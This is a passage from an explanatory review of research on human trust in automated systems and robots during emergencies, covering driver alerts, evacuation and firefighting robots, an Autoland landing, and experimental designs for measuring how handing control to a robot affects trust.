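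| Trial | Alert | Average time to brake, all 20 students | Average time to brake, the 10 with two missed alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None available | 1.62 s | 1.59 s |
| 10 | Correct | 1.29 s | 1.33 s |
| 11 | Missed | 2.63 s | 3.25 s |
| 12 | Missed again for the second group | – | 1.73 s |

The alert made students a third of a second faster when it worked, but when it failed, they were a second slower than before they had it. By then, many were evidently waiting for the alert instead of watching the car in front.

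The statistical test treated repeated measurements from the same student as unrelated, as the test in the oil-rig experiment probably did. In this experiment, that mistake would normally make an effect harder to detect, so the slowdown is fairly convincing. Its size is less certain, because the two groups had received the same treatment up to trial 11, yet the averages imply that one took 3.25 seconds to brake in that trial and the other about 2.0.

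Students who experienced a second missed alert braked almost as quickly as they had without any alert, so the first failure made them more careful. Before the missed alert, 15 of their 27 recorded comments described relying on alerts to judge the situation, compared with 6 of 28 afterwards.

But trust ratings recovered quickly once the alerts worked again. Inagaki and colleagues conclude that drivers may soon start relying on alerts again, and that cars therefore need a technical backup. The ratings are weak evidence for this because neither of the two questions used to measure trust was directly about trust. Students rated how well they understood why the alert had or hadn't sounded, and whether it came at the right time. The timing scale ran from "too late" (1) to "too early" (7), so the best score was 4 and a higher score did not mean more trust.

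Abe, Itoh and Tanaka, in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*, found that false alarms reduced drivers' trust in a warning system and made them slower to brake. False alarms can therefore make a warning-only system less effective, because it needs the driver to respond. Automatic braking would still work if the driver had stopped responding to warnings, but every false alarm would make the car brake unnecessarily.

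### What a higher level costs when the machine fails

People who supervise a highly automated system may struggle when it stops working. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation.

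The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking of the results. A correlation of +1 means the outcome always rose as automation increased, and −1 means it always fell.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
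| Performance after it fails and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit is much better established than the costs. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. With ordinary two-sided tests, only the benefit would have been statistically significant.

Performance after a failure seemed to suffer most when the automation went from gathering and analysing information to choosing what to do. Among experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the correlation was −0.90, though it appears to come from only two experiments. The platform's assistant makes this change at level 4, when it starts recommending a robot instead of just reporting where the fire is. A supervisor at that level still approves every action but may already be less prepared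 to take over.

Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. More automation increased the crews' awareness of the situation, the opposite of what the effect predicts. It did not detectably change their workload or their performance when something failed.

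Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant got stuck, but the automation that guided crews through procedures kept working. The equivalent on the rig would be a fire that spreads while the assistant keeps giving good advice, and testing that would reveal little about what happens when the assistant is wrong. They also object that the awareness test measured whether crews knew which readings mattered rather than what the readings were. With eight crews per condition, the experiment could also have missed a real effect on performance. Crews did rate themselves as further "out of the loop" with more automation.

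The objection about the valve seems the strongest, because the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself. But the objection doesn't show that the effect occurs among experts, and Wickens and colleagues accept that this question is still open.

The meta-analysis did not cover trust. If more automation makes supervisors less aware of the situation, they could come to trust the robot less, because they would disagree with it more often when it was right. But they could also come to trust it more, because they would notice fewer of its mistakes.

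### Who gave the machine its authority

A supervisor can grant authority in the moment, for instance by telling the robot to finish the job alone, or agree before the mission that it may act by itself in certain emergencies. The designer can also build the authority in. Inagaki describes a combat aircraft system that warns the pilot to pull up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and takes control if the pilot doesn't respond.

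Granting the machine authority in the moment takes attention that the supervisor may not have. Inagaki's 2003 chapter cites experiments by Harris, Hancock and others in which people had to decide when to switch on automation. When the workload rose suddenly, this tended to work less well than letting the computer decide. Tired people were also less likely to switch the automation on, even when they should have.

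Agreeing beforehand on what the machine may do avoids this problem. Inagaki's example is a Boeing 757 that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. When the ground warning sounded, the pilots pulled up with maximum thrust but forgot to retract the speed brakes they had extended. Inagaki argues that the aircraft should have retracted them automatically, because nobody would want speed brakes and maximum thrust together. He thinks a machine may take such life-saving actions without an order if the operator has approved them in advance.

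The findings on trust in this section all come from studies in which participants did not choose how much authority the machine had. Itoh and colleagues studied automation that allowed no intervention, and the students in the driving simulator had an alert that could never brake for them. Neither study shows how supervisors' trust changes after they decide to let a machine act alone. Having that choice may itself affect trust. *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures* cites earlier research in which people trusted systems more if they could adjust them, but the findings on how a system's level of control affected trust were ambiguous.

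A supervisor who chose to hand over control might also respond differently to a failure. They might blame themselves for trusting the robot, or blame the robot more. The oil-rig experiment can't show which, because Hastie and colleagues, not the students, decided when each student had high or low control.

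## How far mock emergencies tell us about real ones

No one in the experiments described so far risked dying in a fire or having to explain a bad decision to an inquiry. Most were new to the job, whereas real supervisors may have done it for decades. These differences could change how much people trust a robot, what they let it do, or both. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that mock emergencies are a better guide to how much people say they trust a robot in a real emergency than to how they use it.

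### Danger

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes two online experiments in which people had to find the exit of a virtual building twice, choosing each time whether to follow a robot. In one, people could earn a dollar, but the amount began to fall after 30 seconds and reached zero after 90. In the other, a flashing message announced an emergency, and people would "survive" only if they got out within 60 seconds. The robot led some people straight to the exit and others on a long detour or to a dead end.

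| | Bonus | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the robot in the first round | 85% of 106 | 70% of 129 |
| Followed it again after good guidance | 25 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Followed it again after bad guidance | 42 of 60 | 31 of 60 |
| Said they trusted it in the second round, after bad guidance | 24 of 60 | 22 of 60 |

Bad guidance reduced the share of people who said they trusted the robot by 53 percentage points in both the emergency experiment and the bonus experiment. But 70 per cent of those it had misled followed it again when money was at stake, compared with about half in the emergency. In the bonus experiment, 20 of the 42 who followed the faulty robot again did not say they trusted it, and most of those 20 did so out of curiosity.

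The imagined emergency therefore seems to have made people more cautious. Fewer chose the robot to begin with, and many of those who refused wrote that they didn't want to put their life in the hands of a machine. Yet participants had less to lose than the people in the bonus experiment, since their pay was fixed and nothing happened to those who "died".

Other differences between the experiments could explain part of the gap. Robinette and colleagues recruited separate groups for each experiment and added arms and a sign to the robot in the emergency. Failure was also more obvious in the emergency. A robot that took 90 seconds still got people out in the bonus experiment, but in the emergency they ran out of time before reaching the exit. Six people in the bonus experiment hadn't realised their robot had done badly, compared with two in the emergency.

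Smoke in a real hallway seemed to have the opposite effect. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed an "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, to a conference room. For some volunteers, the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

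Paul Robinette, who ran the study, said that all the volunteers followed the robot, however badly it had performed earlier. That can't quite be true of everyone, because people questioned the robot when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The researchers suggest that the robot had become an authority figure to people under time pressure. *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) compares the result with the earlier virtual experiments and offers two further explanations. Feeling in danger may make people trust a robot too much, or people may welcome sharing the blame if things go badly.

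However, the online and in-person experiments differed in more than danger. The virtual robot had failed at the same task people needed it for next, while the real one had failed at finding a meeting room. People online also had to decide in advance whether they wanted a guide, whereas the in-person volunteers opened a door and found one waiting. The hallway they had come through was full of smoke, so another exit may have looked sensible whoever suggested it. Following the robot shows that the volunteers relied on it, but in this situation it is weak evidence that they trusted it.

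### An evacuee can only follow

Robinette and colleagues warn that an evacuee's trust differs from an operator's. Evacuees cannot affect the robot, so they have to choose between its directions and their own intuition. But if the wheeled robot heads for the wrong stairs, a supervisor can stop it, ask why it went that way, or send a quadcopter to look.

The same loss of trust can therefore lead to different behaviour. A supervisor whose trust in the robot drops by half may keep using it but approve each move. An evacuee whose trust drops as much has to either abandon the robot or follow it. The share of people who gave up on a faulty guide is therefore weak evidence of how many supervisors would take back control, or how much control they would take. The players in the firefighting game were between these two cases, since they could call the robot but not overrule it.

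An evacuee who follows a bad robot may die, while a supervisor onshore risks other people's lives and perhaps their own career. Ullrich and colleagues' suggestion that personal danger increases trust may not apply to a supervisor who is physically safe.

Supervisors are most like evacuees when they are too busy to do more than approve what the assistant proposes. If people under pressure follow a robot they have just seen break down, some supervisors may approve proposals from an assistant that has just made a mistake. The smoke experiment makes this plausible but doesn't test it.

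### What rescuers want to hand over

Rescue workers are willing to let robots gather information but much less willing to let them decide. For *Mutual Shaping in Swarm Robotics* (2020), Carrillo-Zapata, Milner and colleagues held focus groups with 23 staff from three fire and rescue services in Britain and Spain to discuss swarms, which are large groups of simple robots that coordinate among themselves. More than half thought robots would be most useful for tasks such as finding victims and mapping a building. Far fewer chose putting out the fire, which is the job of the wheeled robot on the rig.

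Fifteen of the 23 firefighters preferred semi-autonomous robots. The firefighters worried that a robot might not foresee side effects. If it opened a window, for example, the change in airflow could feed the fire. Yet all but one said they were very or extremely likely to accept help from robots, so their reluctance to let robots decide was not a general dislike of the machines.

In *Underground mine rescue robotic systems*, Bakzadeh, Alhaj-Bedar and colleagues (2026) found a similar division when they interviewed ten mine rescue specialists, seven of whom had worked in a real mine emergency. One wanted a robot to provide data but make no decisions. Another wanted to control its actions "unless I'm desperate". They did accept some autonomy within limits they had set, such as a robot that turns back by itself when it finds a fire or a survivor.

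If rescuers in real emergencies hand over control only when everything else has failed, handovers will be most common in the worst emergencies, where the robot is also most likely to fail. Trust could then be lower after handovers even if the handovers themselves did not reduce it.

Several of the specialists wanted proof before they would trust a robot, with reason. Bakzadeh and colleagues describe the problems rescuers had with robots at real mine disasters. At the Sago mine in 2006, a robot's cable became tangled and it lost power within the first 40 feet. At Crandall Canyon a year later, dust interfered with a robot's sensors and the ground was unstable. At Beaconsfield in Australia, rescuers couldn't use the robot because the tunnels were too tight.

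The first impressions that Hastie and colleagues reported among students may not hold for experts, because experience could make a first mission count for less. Suppose a student and an expert both expect the robot to succeed 70 per cent of the time. The student is guessing, with the confidence that five earlier calls would justify, while the expert has seen 50 calls with similar robots. After three successes, the student's estimate should rise to about 81 per cent and the expert's to only about 72.

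However, years of fighting fires don't provide 50 calls' worth of evidence about a new robot. An expert may know how to handle the fire without knowing whether the robot works. Some of the rescuers' comments suggest that early results would strongly influence them. One mine specialist thought a single successful mission was enough to justify using a robot, and a firefighter warned that the first failure would end the whole idea.

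These comments are about success and failure, though, not who made the decisions. Experts learn little from watching the robot follow a familiar procedure, so if they do form a lasting first impression, it will probably come from how well the robot performs.

The rescuers also only stated preferences, and nobody in either study handed anything to a robot. Several firefighters favoured robots under full human control before their discussion sessions, but most of them had dropped the idea by the end, and the hosts, who were swarm researchers, may have encouraged this. "Semi-autonomous" could also describe much of the ten-level scale, including level 5, at which the students approved the assistant's choices, so the firefighters might have accepted the rig's low-control mission as it was.

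Real rescues can also be much slower than the one on the rig. One of the mine specialists wanted an update every 10 to 15 minutes, to leave time to think and plan. At that pace, a supervisor could check every proposal and would have far less reason to let the robot act alone.

### Having to answer for the outcome

One of the firefighters gave a reason for refusing autonomy that had more to do with publicity than with how well robots work. A robot might save people a thousand times, but if it failed once and somebody died, the press would report that firefighters had sat outside and done nothing. The firefighter called this a "corporate risk" that the service would not accept.

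A supervisor can therefore trust a robot more than themselves and still keep control, which an observer could mistake for distrust. Suppose a supervisor thinks the robot would succeed in 95 of 100 emergencies and they would succeed in 90, but expects three times as much blame for each of the robot's failures as for each of their own. The robot's five failures would bring as much blame as 15 of the supervisor's, so keeping control and failing ten times is safer for the supervisor's career.

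Ullrich and colleagues suggest that blame could also encourage a handover, if a supervisor hopes to share responsibility with the machine. Whether it encourages or discourages one probably depends on the employer's rules. Webb and Hunt propose that teams agree before a mission who is morally and legally responsible for the robot's actions, including commanders, technicians and manufacturers as well as the immediate user. A supervisor who knows that the service has approved level 7 for searching empty buildings has less to fear from using it.

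The firefighters also wanted robots to store their data with timestamps, for use in internal investigations. After a mission, a supervisor could use such a record to see which of the robot's successes had depended on a correction, and would then be less likely to trust it too much or too little. Students on the rig had no such review and would not have to explain why they had sent the wheeled robot.

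### In the room or on a screen

In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of physical presence. They randomly assigned 28 people to guard computer servers either in real campus buildings or in an on-screen copy of them. Robots patrolled the server rooms and sent an alert when they spotted an intruder. Participants had to reach the room in time to stop the attack, while also keeping the servers from overheating.

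Trust scores on 14 items from Schaefer's scale did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.66). With 14 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more, so this is weak evidence that trust was equal.

The interviews suggest that people reached similar scores for different reasons. In the real buildings, people trusted the robots partly because they were physically in the room, but preferred to check for themselves. One person called the robots glorified security cameras. In the virtual version, people talked about whether the alerts had been accurate, and more often described the robots as assistants or teammates. The researchers who sorted these comments knew which group each person was in, which may have exaggerated the difference.

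People also worked differently. Those in the real buildings mostly stayed in the monitoring room and watched the screens, while those in the virtual buildings patrolled more often. At the end, the real task was more physically demanding and the virtual one more mentally demanding. A simulation could therefore give the right average for trust and still mislead designers about when supervisors will check on a robot and which failures matter. If a supervisor's trust depends on accurate alerts, one missed alert may damage it more than if the supervisor had been checking anyway.

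For a supervisor onshore, this difference may be less serious than it sounds, because remote supervisors see their robots on a screen even when the fire is real. In that respect, a simulation resembles the job. The oil-rig experiment resembled it less, because the students had a talking robot head in front of them and could not see the robots doing the work.

### Trust in a team formed on the spot

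Swift trust, the provisional trust of a newly formed team, depends partly on what people have heard about the robot or its owner. Drawing on earlier work, Webb and Hunt list other factors, including the surroundings, each person's general tendency to trust, and superficial cues such as the robot's appearance.

In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, Milivojevic, Sobhani and colleagues (2024) observed swift trust in 22 people at a former department store in Bristol. Twenty were members of the public, one was a police officer and one was a firefighter. Each searched a mock fire scene for gas leaks with two small wheeled robots that hidden experimenters drove. Participants needed a robot's help to inspect some of the leaks.

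Some participants dismissed the robots as toys, while another thought they looked like well-made Mars rovers. One reasoned that the university wouldn't have invited the public unless it trusted the robots. Participants in any university experiment, including the oil-rig and smoke studies, may feel the same reassurance. In a real emergency, it would have to come from the fire service's reputation.

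Chance also influenced which robot people preferred. Most set off anticlockwise, the same way as the blue robot, and ended up doing more of the joint inspections with it. Some thought one robot was much faster than the other, although both had the same hardware and moved at about the same speed.

The robots stopped responding to half of the participants for three minutes. These participants reported significantly less trust at the end than the others. The test treated ratings from before and after the search as unrelated, as the oil-rig test probably did, but this matters less here because the main comparison is between different people. Some participants trusted the robots again once the robots responded, though not as much as before. One participant reported that they would have died in a real gas leak, and that trust, once broken, was gone for good.

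Experience may quickly replace swift trust. Ullrich and colleagues had 110 people imagine leaving their cat with a feeding robot during a four-week holiday and decide each day whether to check on it. As the robot kept succeeding, people trusted it more and checked less. Seeing a demonstration or reading other people's reports had little or only temporary effect. But a supervisor with three minutes, rather than weeks of imagined experience, may have to decide on reputation and appearance alone.

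Webb and Hunt aim for sufficient trust, which suits such teams because it ties the trust they need to the task. A team with high trust in a slow robot might let it map an empty building with full autonomy, but Webb and Hunt would have a human take more control of an unreliable drone flying near civilians. They think some decisions involve such difficult moral choices that no robot could earn enough trust to make them alone.

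The weakness of this approach is that trust can be sufficient without being justified. A supervisor may trust the robot enough to send it into the east tower even though it can't climb the stairs. The team would work smoothly until the robot got stuck. Sufficient trust therefore has to come with some evidence of what the robot can do, which a newly formed team lacks.

It is also hard to tell during a real mission whether people trust the robot enough. Webb and Hunt rule out pop-up survey questions because these would be unwelcome in a high-risk operation. They suggest inferring trust from behaviour, such as how often people override the robot, or from physical signs, such as where people look. In a real emergency, these signs could also reflect fear or overload.

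### A real handover over Colorado

On 20 December 2025, two pilots let Garmin's Autoland land their aircraft in an emergency. The system can take over a small aircraft and land it without human help. According to Sweeney and Ali (2025), in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system*, the twin-engine King Air was carrying no passengers when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland switched itself on, as designed. The company that operated the aircraft said the pilots left Autoland on because the situation was complex, and were ready to take back control if it malfunctioned.

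The pilots gave up a great deal of control. *King Air autolands in Colorado*, an account from AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes how the system chose an airport near Denver, flew there, made the radio calls, landed and stopped on the runway. The recording of the airport's tower frequency contains no calls from the pilots. They could still intervene, which makes the arrangement close to level 7. The system started the handover, and the pilots decided to let it continue.

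This flight was a real emergency with trained professionals whose own lives were at risk, so it avoids most of the weaknesses of the mock ones. But it can't show how a handover affects trust, because nobody measured the pilots' trust before or after the flight, and there was no similar crew that landed by hand to compare them with. The pilots may have left the system on because they trusted it, or because they were wearing oxygen masks and were already busy. Even if they now trust it more, the reason could be the successful landing rather than the handover.

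More cases would help, but they are rare. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but this was still its only recorded use in a real emergency (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). One success is also weak evidence of reliability, since a system that worked only half the time would have an even chance of succeeding in a single emergency.

The official record of such a case can be misleading too. Both pilots in the Autoland landing were conscious and had chosen not to intervene, but Autoland's automated message to the tower gave "pilot incapacitation" as the reason for the landing, and early news reports repeated this. A researcher with only the radio recording would have concluded that the pilots had made no decision to study.

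## Experiments that could isolate the effect of handing over control

Real emergencies like the one over Colorado are rare, so the evidence will have to come mainly from experiments. No single design can answer every version of the question, but one of the simplest is best for the version that Hastie and colleagues asked. Researchers would give different people different amounts of control on their first mission and keep the robot's behavior the same for everyone.

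### Separate groups on a first mission

Researchers could randomly assign each supervisor either to keep control or to hand it over, run one mission, and compare the two groups' trust afterwards. Each supervisor experiences only one arrangement, so the carryover that complicates the oil-rig results cannot occur. The difference in trust between the groups estimates the whole effect of the handover, including any part due to the robot performing better or worse with more freedom.

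The drawback is that the design needs many people, because differences in their general scepticism add noise here, whereas they cancel out in a crossover. Researchers usually choose a sample size that gives 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. They often express the size of the effect as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a *d* of 0.5 is a medium effect.

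| True effect (*d*) | Points on the oil-rig trust scale | People needed in each group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 393 |
| 0.4 | 5.4 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 64 |
| 1.2 | 16.1 | 12 or 13 |

The first three sample sizes come from MRC CBU's *Sample sizes for testing differences in an unpaired t-test*, a reference page from a brain research unit in Cambridge. The middle column uses the standard deviation of 13.4 that Lopes and colleagues reported. With 12 people in one group and 13 in the other, as in the oil-rig experiment's first mission, researchers can reliably detect only a very large effect.

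Few researchers in the field report a power analysis. In *Have I Got the Power?*, Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022) found 68 experiments with human participants in the proceedings of two robotics conferences, and only five of the papers reported one. They point out that even an experiment with 30 people per group would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting a medium effect. Pan and colleagues calculated their sample size in advance, but for the comparison between levels of autonomy, not between the two orders.

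Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they detect. Suppose the true effect is 0.5. With groups of 12 and 13, a difference is statistically significant only if it is at least 0.83, so every significant result in the right direction overstates the effect by at least two-thirds.

Measuring people's trust before the mission can reduce the number of participants needed. If earlier trust has a correlation of 0.6 with later trust, adjusting for it removes 36 per cent of the variance in the later ratings, and about 41 people per group are enough instead of 64. The adjustment won't bias the comparison, because the handover can't have affected a rating made before it. However many people take part, researchers can't use this design to learn how a handover affects trust on the tenth mission, when supervisors know the robot better.

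### A good robot and a poor one

A handover may affect trust differently depending on how well the robot works. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning both the level of autonomy and the robot's reliability, which makes four groups. In this invented example, the numbers are average trust scores out of 100.

| | Supervisor keeps control | Supervisor hands over control | Effect of the handover |
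|---|---|---|---|
| Good robot | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| Poor robot | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| Average | 55 | 55 | 0 |

Handing over control changes trust in each robot by ten points, but in opposite directions, so researchers who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that it makes no difference. They should also compare the two effects, which here differ by 20 points. This pattern is expected if a handover mainly helps supervisors see more clearly what the robot can do.

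The number of people needed depends on how the handover changes trust in each robot. If trust scores have a standard deviation of 20, about 32 people in each of the four groups would be enough to detect this 20-point difference. But if the handover raised trust in the good robot by ten points and left trust in the poor one unchanged, the difference would be only ten points, and each group would need about 126 people.

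The design fails if supervisors can see the robot's faults in only one of the arrangements. For example, a supervisor who makes every choice can't see that the robot has poor judgement. Faults in movement, such as a jammed wheel, are easier to show to supervisors in all the arrangements. The 2025 experiment that combined five levels of automation with three levels of reliability had a suitable structure, but it didn't measure trust.

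### Choosing a handover and being given one

In both of these designs the researchers decide who hands over control, so neither design can show whether having the choice affects trust. A yoked design is meant to test that. Researchers pair supervisors and toss a coin to decide which one chooses the robot's level of autonomy. The partner gets the same levels at the same moments but has no say in them. If the chooser hands over control after 40 seconds and takes it back after 130, control changes hands at those moments in the partner's mission too. Any difference in trust between choosers and partners then seems to come from having the choice.

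The psychologist Russell Church argued in 1964 that such comparisons favour the person who is in charge. Suppose half of supervisors find a robot's actions easy to follow, and their trust rises by ten points if the robot acts alone. The other half find its actions hard to follow, and their trust falls by ten points. Nobody's trust changes if they keep control, and choosing has no effect of its own.

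Half the choosers would benefit from a handover, so they choose one and gain ten points. The other half keep control and their scores don't change, so choosers gain five points on average. Each partner gets whatever their chooser picked. Among the partners who have to hand over control, half gain ten points and half lose ten, so their average change is zero. Choosing therefore appears to add five points, an error that recruiting more pairs would not remove.

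Timing can cause the same problem. *Self-selection of feedback*, a study of how people learn movements, points out that yoked partners get feedback when they might not have asked for it and miss it when it would have helped them learn. A supervisor may likewise hand over control because a second alarm has sounded. If the yoked partner hears no alarm at that moment, the handover comes when they have attention to spare.

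Cormier (1974), in *Bias in Avoidance-Yoked Eyelid Conditioning Comparisons*, tested Church's objection on a well-known result. In a 1961 experiment, people who could avoid a puff of air to the eye by blinking in time learned to blink more reliably than yoked partners, who got the same puffs whatever they did. Cormier ran three experiments on 228 rabbits, with methods such as matching the animals beforehand and yoking an animal to itself. He concluded that the difference came from the bias Church had described.

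Yoking each subject to a record of its own earlier session, rather than to a partner, removes differences between partners. In *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning*, researchers recorded when each of eight mice received shocks for pressing one lever, then delivered shocks at the same times while that mouse had access to a different lever. On the rig, researchers could replay a supervisor's own choices in a second mission. But the replay has to come second, when the supervisor already knows the robot, so this reintroduces the carryover that separate groups avoid.

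Church's bias may be a real benefit to an employer. If letting supervisors choose gives each one the arrangement that suits them, the five points are a reason to do so. Researchers would be wrong only if they attributed the five points to the feeling of being in charge.

Experiments on learning movements suggest that this feeling may have little effect. McKay, Yantha and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Analytic Findings of the Self-Controlled Motor Learning Literature*, combined 52 results from 2,061 people who either chose some aspect of their practice or were yoked to someone who did, meaning that they followed that person's choices. Choosing seemed to improve learning by 0.44 standard deviations, but only published studies showed a benefit, and the estimate fell to 0.11 after a correction for selective reporting. Detecting an effect that small would take roughly 1,400 people per group. St.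 Germain (2023) also compared choosers with yoked partners and found that choosing neither improved learning nor made people feel more autonomous. Trust might respond differently, but the results of a small yoked experiment on trust should be treated with the same caution.

### Tossing a coin at every decision

Researchers can also randomise the level of autonomy many times within one mission. Before each decision, software assigns it to the supervisor or the robot at random, with equal probability, and the supervisor rates their trust shortly afterwards. Comparing the ratings that follow the robot's decisions with those that follow the supervisor's gives the immediate effect of a handover. Because each person contributes many comparisons, this design needs far fewer people than one that compares separate groups.

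The effect of a handover is hard to isolate because it carries over into later decisions. Suppose each handover raises trust by four points and half of any rise remains at the next decision. If researchers alternated decisions with and without a handover, every decision without one would come right after a handover, when trust was still partly raised. The measured difference would settle at 2.7 points instead of four. If a coin toss determined whether each decision included a handover, the trust remaining from earlier decisions would be the same on average for both kinds, so the comparison would give the correct four points.

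Those four points don't measure the effect of handing over a whole mission. If the robot made every decision, the lasting effects of each handover would add up, and trust would eventually be eight points higher than if it made none. That figure is right only if a tenth handover in a row affects trust as much as the first. It may not, because supervisors in this experiment never hand over control for long and may come to distrust a system that keeps changing who is in charge.

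Williams and colleagues provide some evidence of how long changes in trust last. They had 51 people supervise a simulated swarm searching for 30 survivors. Participants reported rises and falls in their trust in five-point increments, and the simulation paused if 45 seconds passed without a report. In the fitted models, nearly all of a person's trust carried over from one time step to the next. If each time step is one second, as the units suggest, half of a change would fade in 24 seconds to almost six minutes, depending on the type of person and how well the swarm was doing.

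The longer half-life estimates may be too high, because the researchers probably treated trust as constant between reports, which would make it look more persistent. But even a one-minute half-life is long in a three-minute emergency. The oil-rig mission also included only about three requests to the supervisor, so this design would need a longer fire with many more decisions.

### Learning from free choices

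A company using its own records has to adjust for how much supervisors trusted the robot before each handover. This works only if the records are complete, the trust ratings are accurate, and supervisors sometimes handed over control despite low trust and sometimes kept it despite high trust.

Researchers can partly check whether adjusting for earlier trust and workload has worked by looking at trust measured even earlier. For example, a handover on Thursday can't have affected trust on Monday. If researchers adjust for Wednesday's trust and workload and still find that people who handed over on Thursday had been more trusting on Monday, the adjustment has missed something, perhaps because Wednesday's questionnaire was inaccurate.

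A company could get better evidence by randomising the system's starting level while leaving supervisors free to change it. Suppose starting at level 7 instead of level 5 leads 40 more in every 100 supervisors to work at level 7, and average trust is two points higher. If the starting level affected trust only by changing the level people used, and the higher start led nobody to choose a lower level, the average effect on those whose level it changed was 2 ÷ 0.4, or five points. The first assumption could be wrong, since supervisors might take a high starting level as a sign that the company has confidence in the robot.

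### Why adjusting for performance can mislead

Because performance affects trust so strongly, researchers may want to compare only missions that went equally well. This can create a false effect even in a perfectly randomised experiment. In an invented example, half the fires are easy, half are hard, and only the robot can put out the hard ones. Trust depends only on the fire's difficulty, so the handover has no effect on it.

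| | Supervisor hands over control | Supervisor keeps control |
|---|---|---|
| Easy fire | Put out, trust 70 | Put out, trust 70 |
| Hard fire | Put out, trust 50 | Not put out, trust 50 |
| Average trust, all fires | 60 | 60 |
| Average trust, only fires that were put out | 60 | 70 |

The comparison of all fires correctly shows no effect. Among successful missions, the handover seems to lower trust by ten points, because supervisors who kept control succeeded only with the easy fires. Statistically adjusting for success creates the same bias whenever something unmeasured, here the difficulty of the fire, affects both performance and trust. The rough calculation that accuracy could explain the whole effect in Pan's robot-arm experiment is also valid only if no unmeasured factor affected both accuracy and trust.

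It is safer to make performance equal by design, with a robot that follows the same script in every group.

### People who drop out of the analysis

Excluding people for something that happened during the session can cause the same kind of bias. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, ran a pilot study in Canada in which 29 people solved puzzles with a small talking robot. The robot offered some people help and encouragement, but gave others only basic guidance and answers to their questions. No hidden operator controlled the robot in either condition, so the study doesn't test a handover, but it shows how easily randomisation can weaken.

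Software randomly assigned people to a condition when they signed up. Several didn't attend, and their replacements took the next free slot instead of being randomly assigned. Heron and Lau call the resulting groups, of 13 and 16 people, "semi-random". In the group with the basic robot, 54 per cent had used robots before, compared with 25 per cent in the other group. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.14), but with so few people, even a large imbalance could be non-significant.

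Heron and Lau's later decision to leave five sessions out of their main analysis probably mattered more. In those sessions, speech recognition failed in over 60 per cent of exchanges. With all 29 people included, the helpful robot scored about seven points higher on each of two trust scales, but both margins of error included zero. Without the five, it scored about 15 points higher on one scale and 13 on the other, and neither margin of error included zero.

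Heron and Lau excluded sessions in which communication broke down. They reason that a robot that can't understand people can't adapt to them, so those sessions didn't really test its helpfulness. That is fair, but they also warn that the robot's manner may have influenced how often communication broke down. If so, the exclusions removed different kinds of people from the two groups. They were right not to adjust for task performance, because the robot's manner might have affected trust by changing performance.

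Researchers can prevent most of this by assigning people to groups only after they arrive. They should then analyse everyone in their assigned group, whatever went wrong, and make any exclusions only in a second analysis.

### How to show that a handover makes no difference

A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, so a non-significant result isn't enough to show that a handover makes no difference. In an equivalence test, researchers first decide on the smallest difference that would matter, then test whether they can rule out anything larger in either direction. They might choose five points on the trust scale, which is about how much final trust differed in Yang's picture experiment when the aid's reliability differed by four percentage points. At the usual 5 per cent level, they can call the two arrangements equivalent if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference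 lies entirely between −5 and +5.

With groups of 12 and 13 and the oil-rig standard deviation, the interval would run from about −9 to +9 even if the two averages were identical, so the experiment could never show equivalence. Each group would need about 125 people to give an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence when there is truly no difference. Equivalence testing is also useful in very large studies because, as Bartlett and colleagues note, even uninterestingly small differences become statistically significant with hundreds or thousands of people.

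The five-point limit means little if researchers choose it after seeing the results. Preregistration prevents this by having them publish a dated plan before they collect data. The plan states the main comparison, the trust measure, the sample size, the exclusions and the smallest difference that matters. If Hastie and colleagues had named the errors item in advance, readers wouldn't need to worry about the other thirteen items. Readers would also have less reason to suspect that the results had influenced Rebensky and colleagues' outlier rule if it had been published first.

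A study plan doesn't make a biased comparison fair or ensure that anyone publishes a disappointing result. Some journals therefore accept papers based on the plan, before the results exist. That would help with the problem McKay and colleagues found, where only the published studies showed a benefit.

### What a simulation can contribute

Simulating supervisors on a computer is much cheaper than recruiting them, but a simulation can't test an effect that its author has written into it. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) simulates five people working with five robots. The simulated people's trust rises after successes and falls after failures, at rates that Kalluri set. These rules make more reliable robots end up more trusted, so running the simulation more times wouldn't test whether reliability raises trust.

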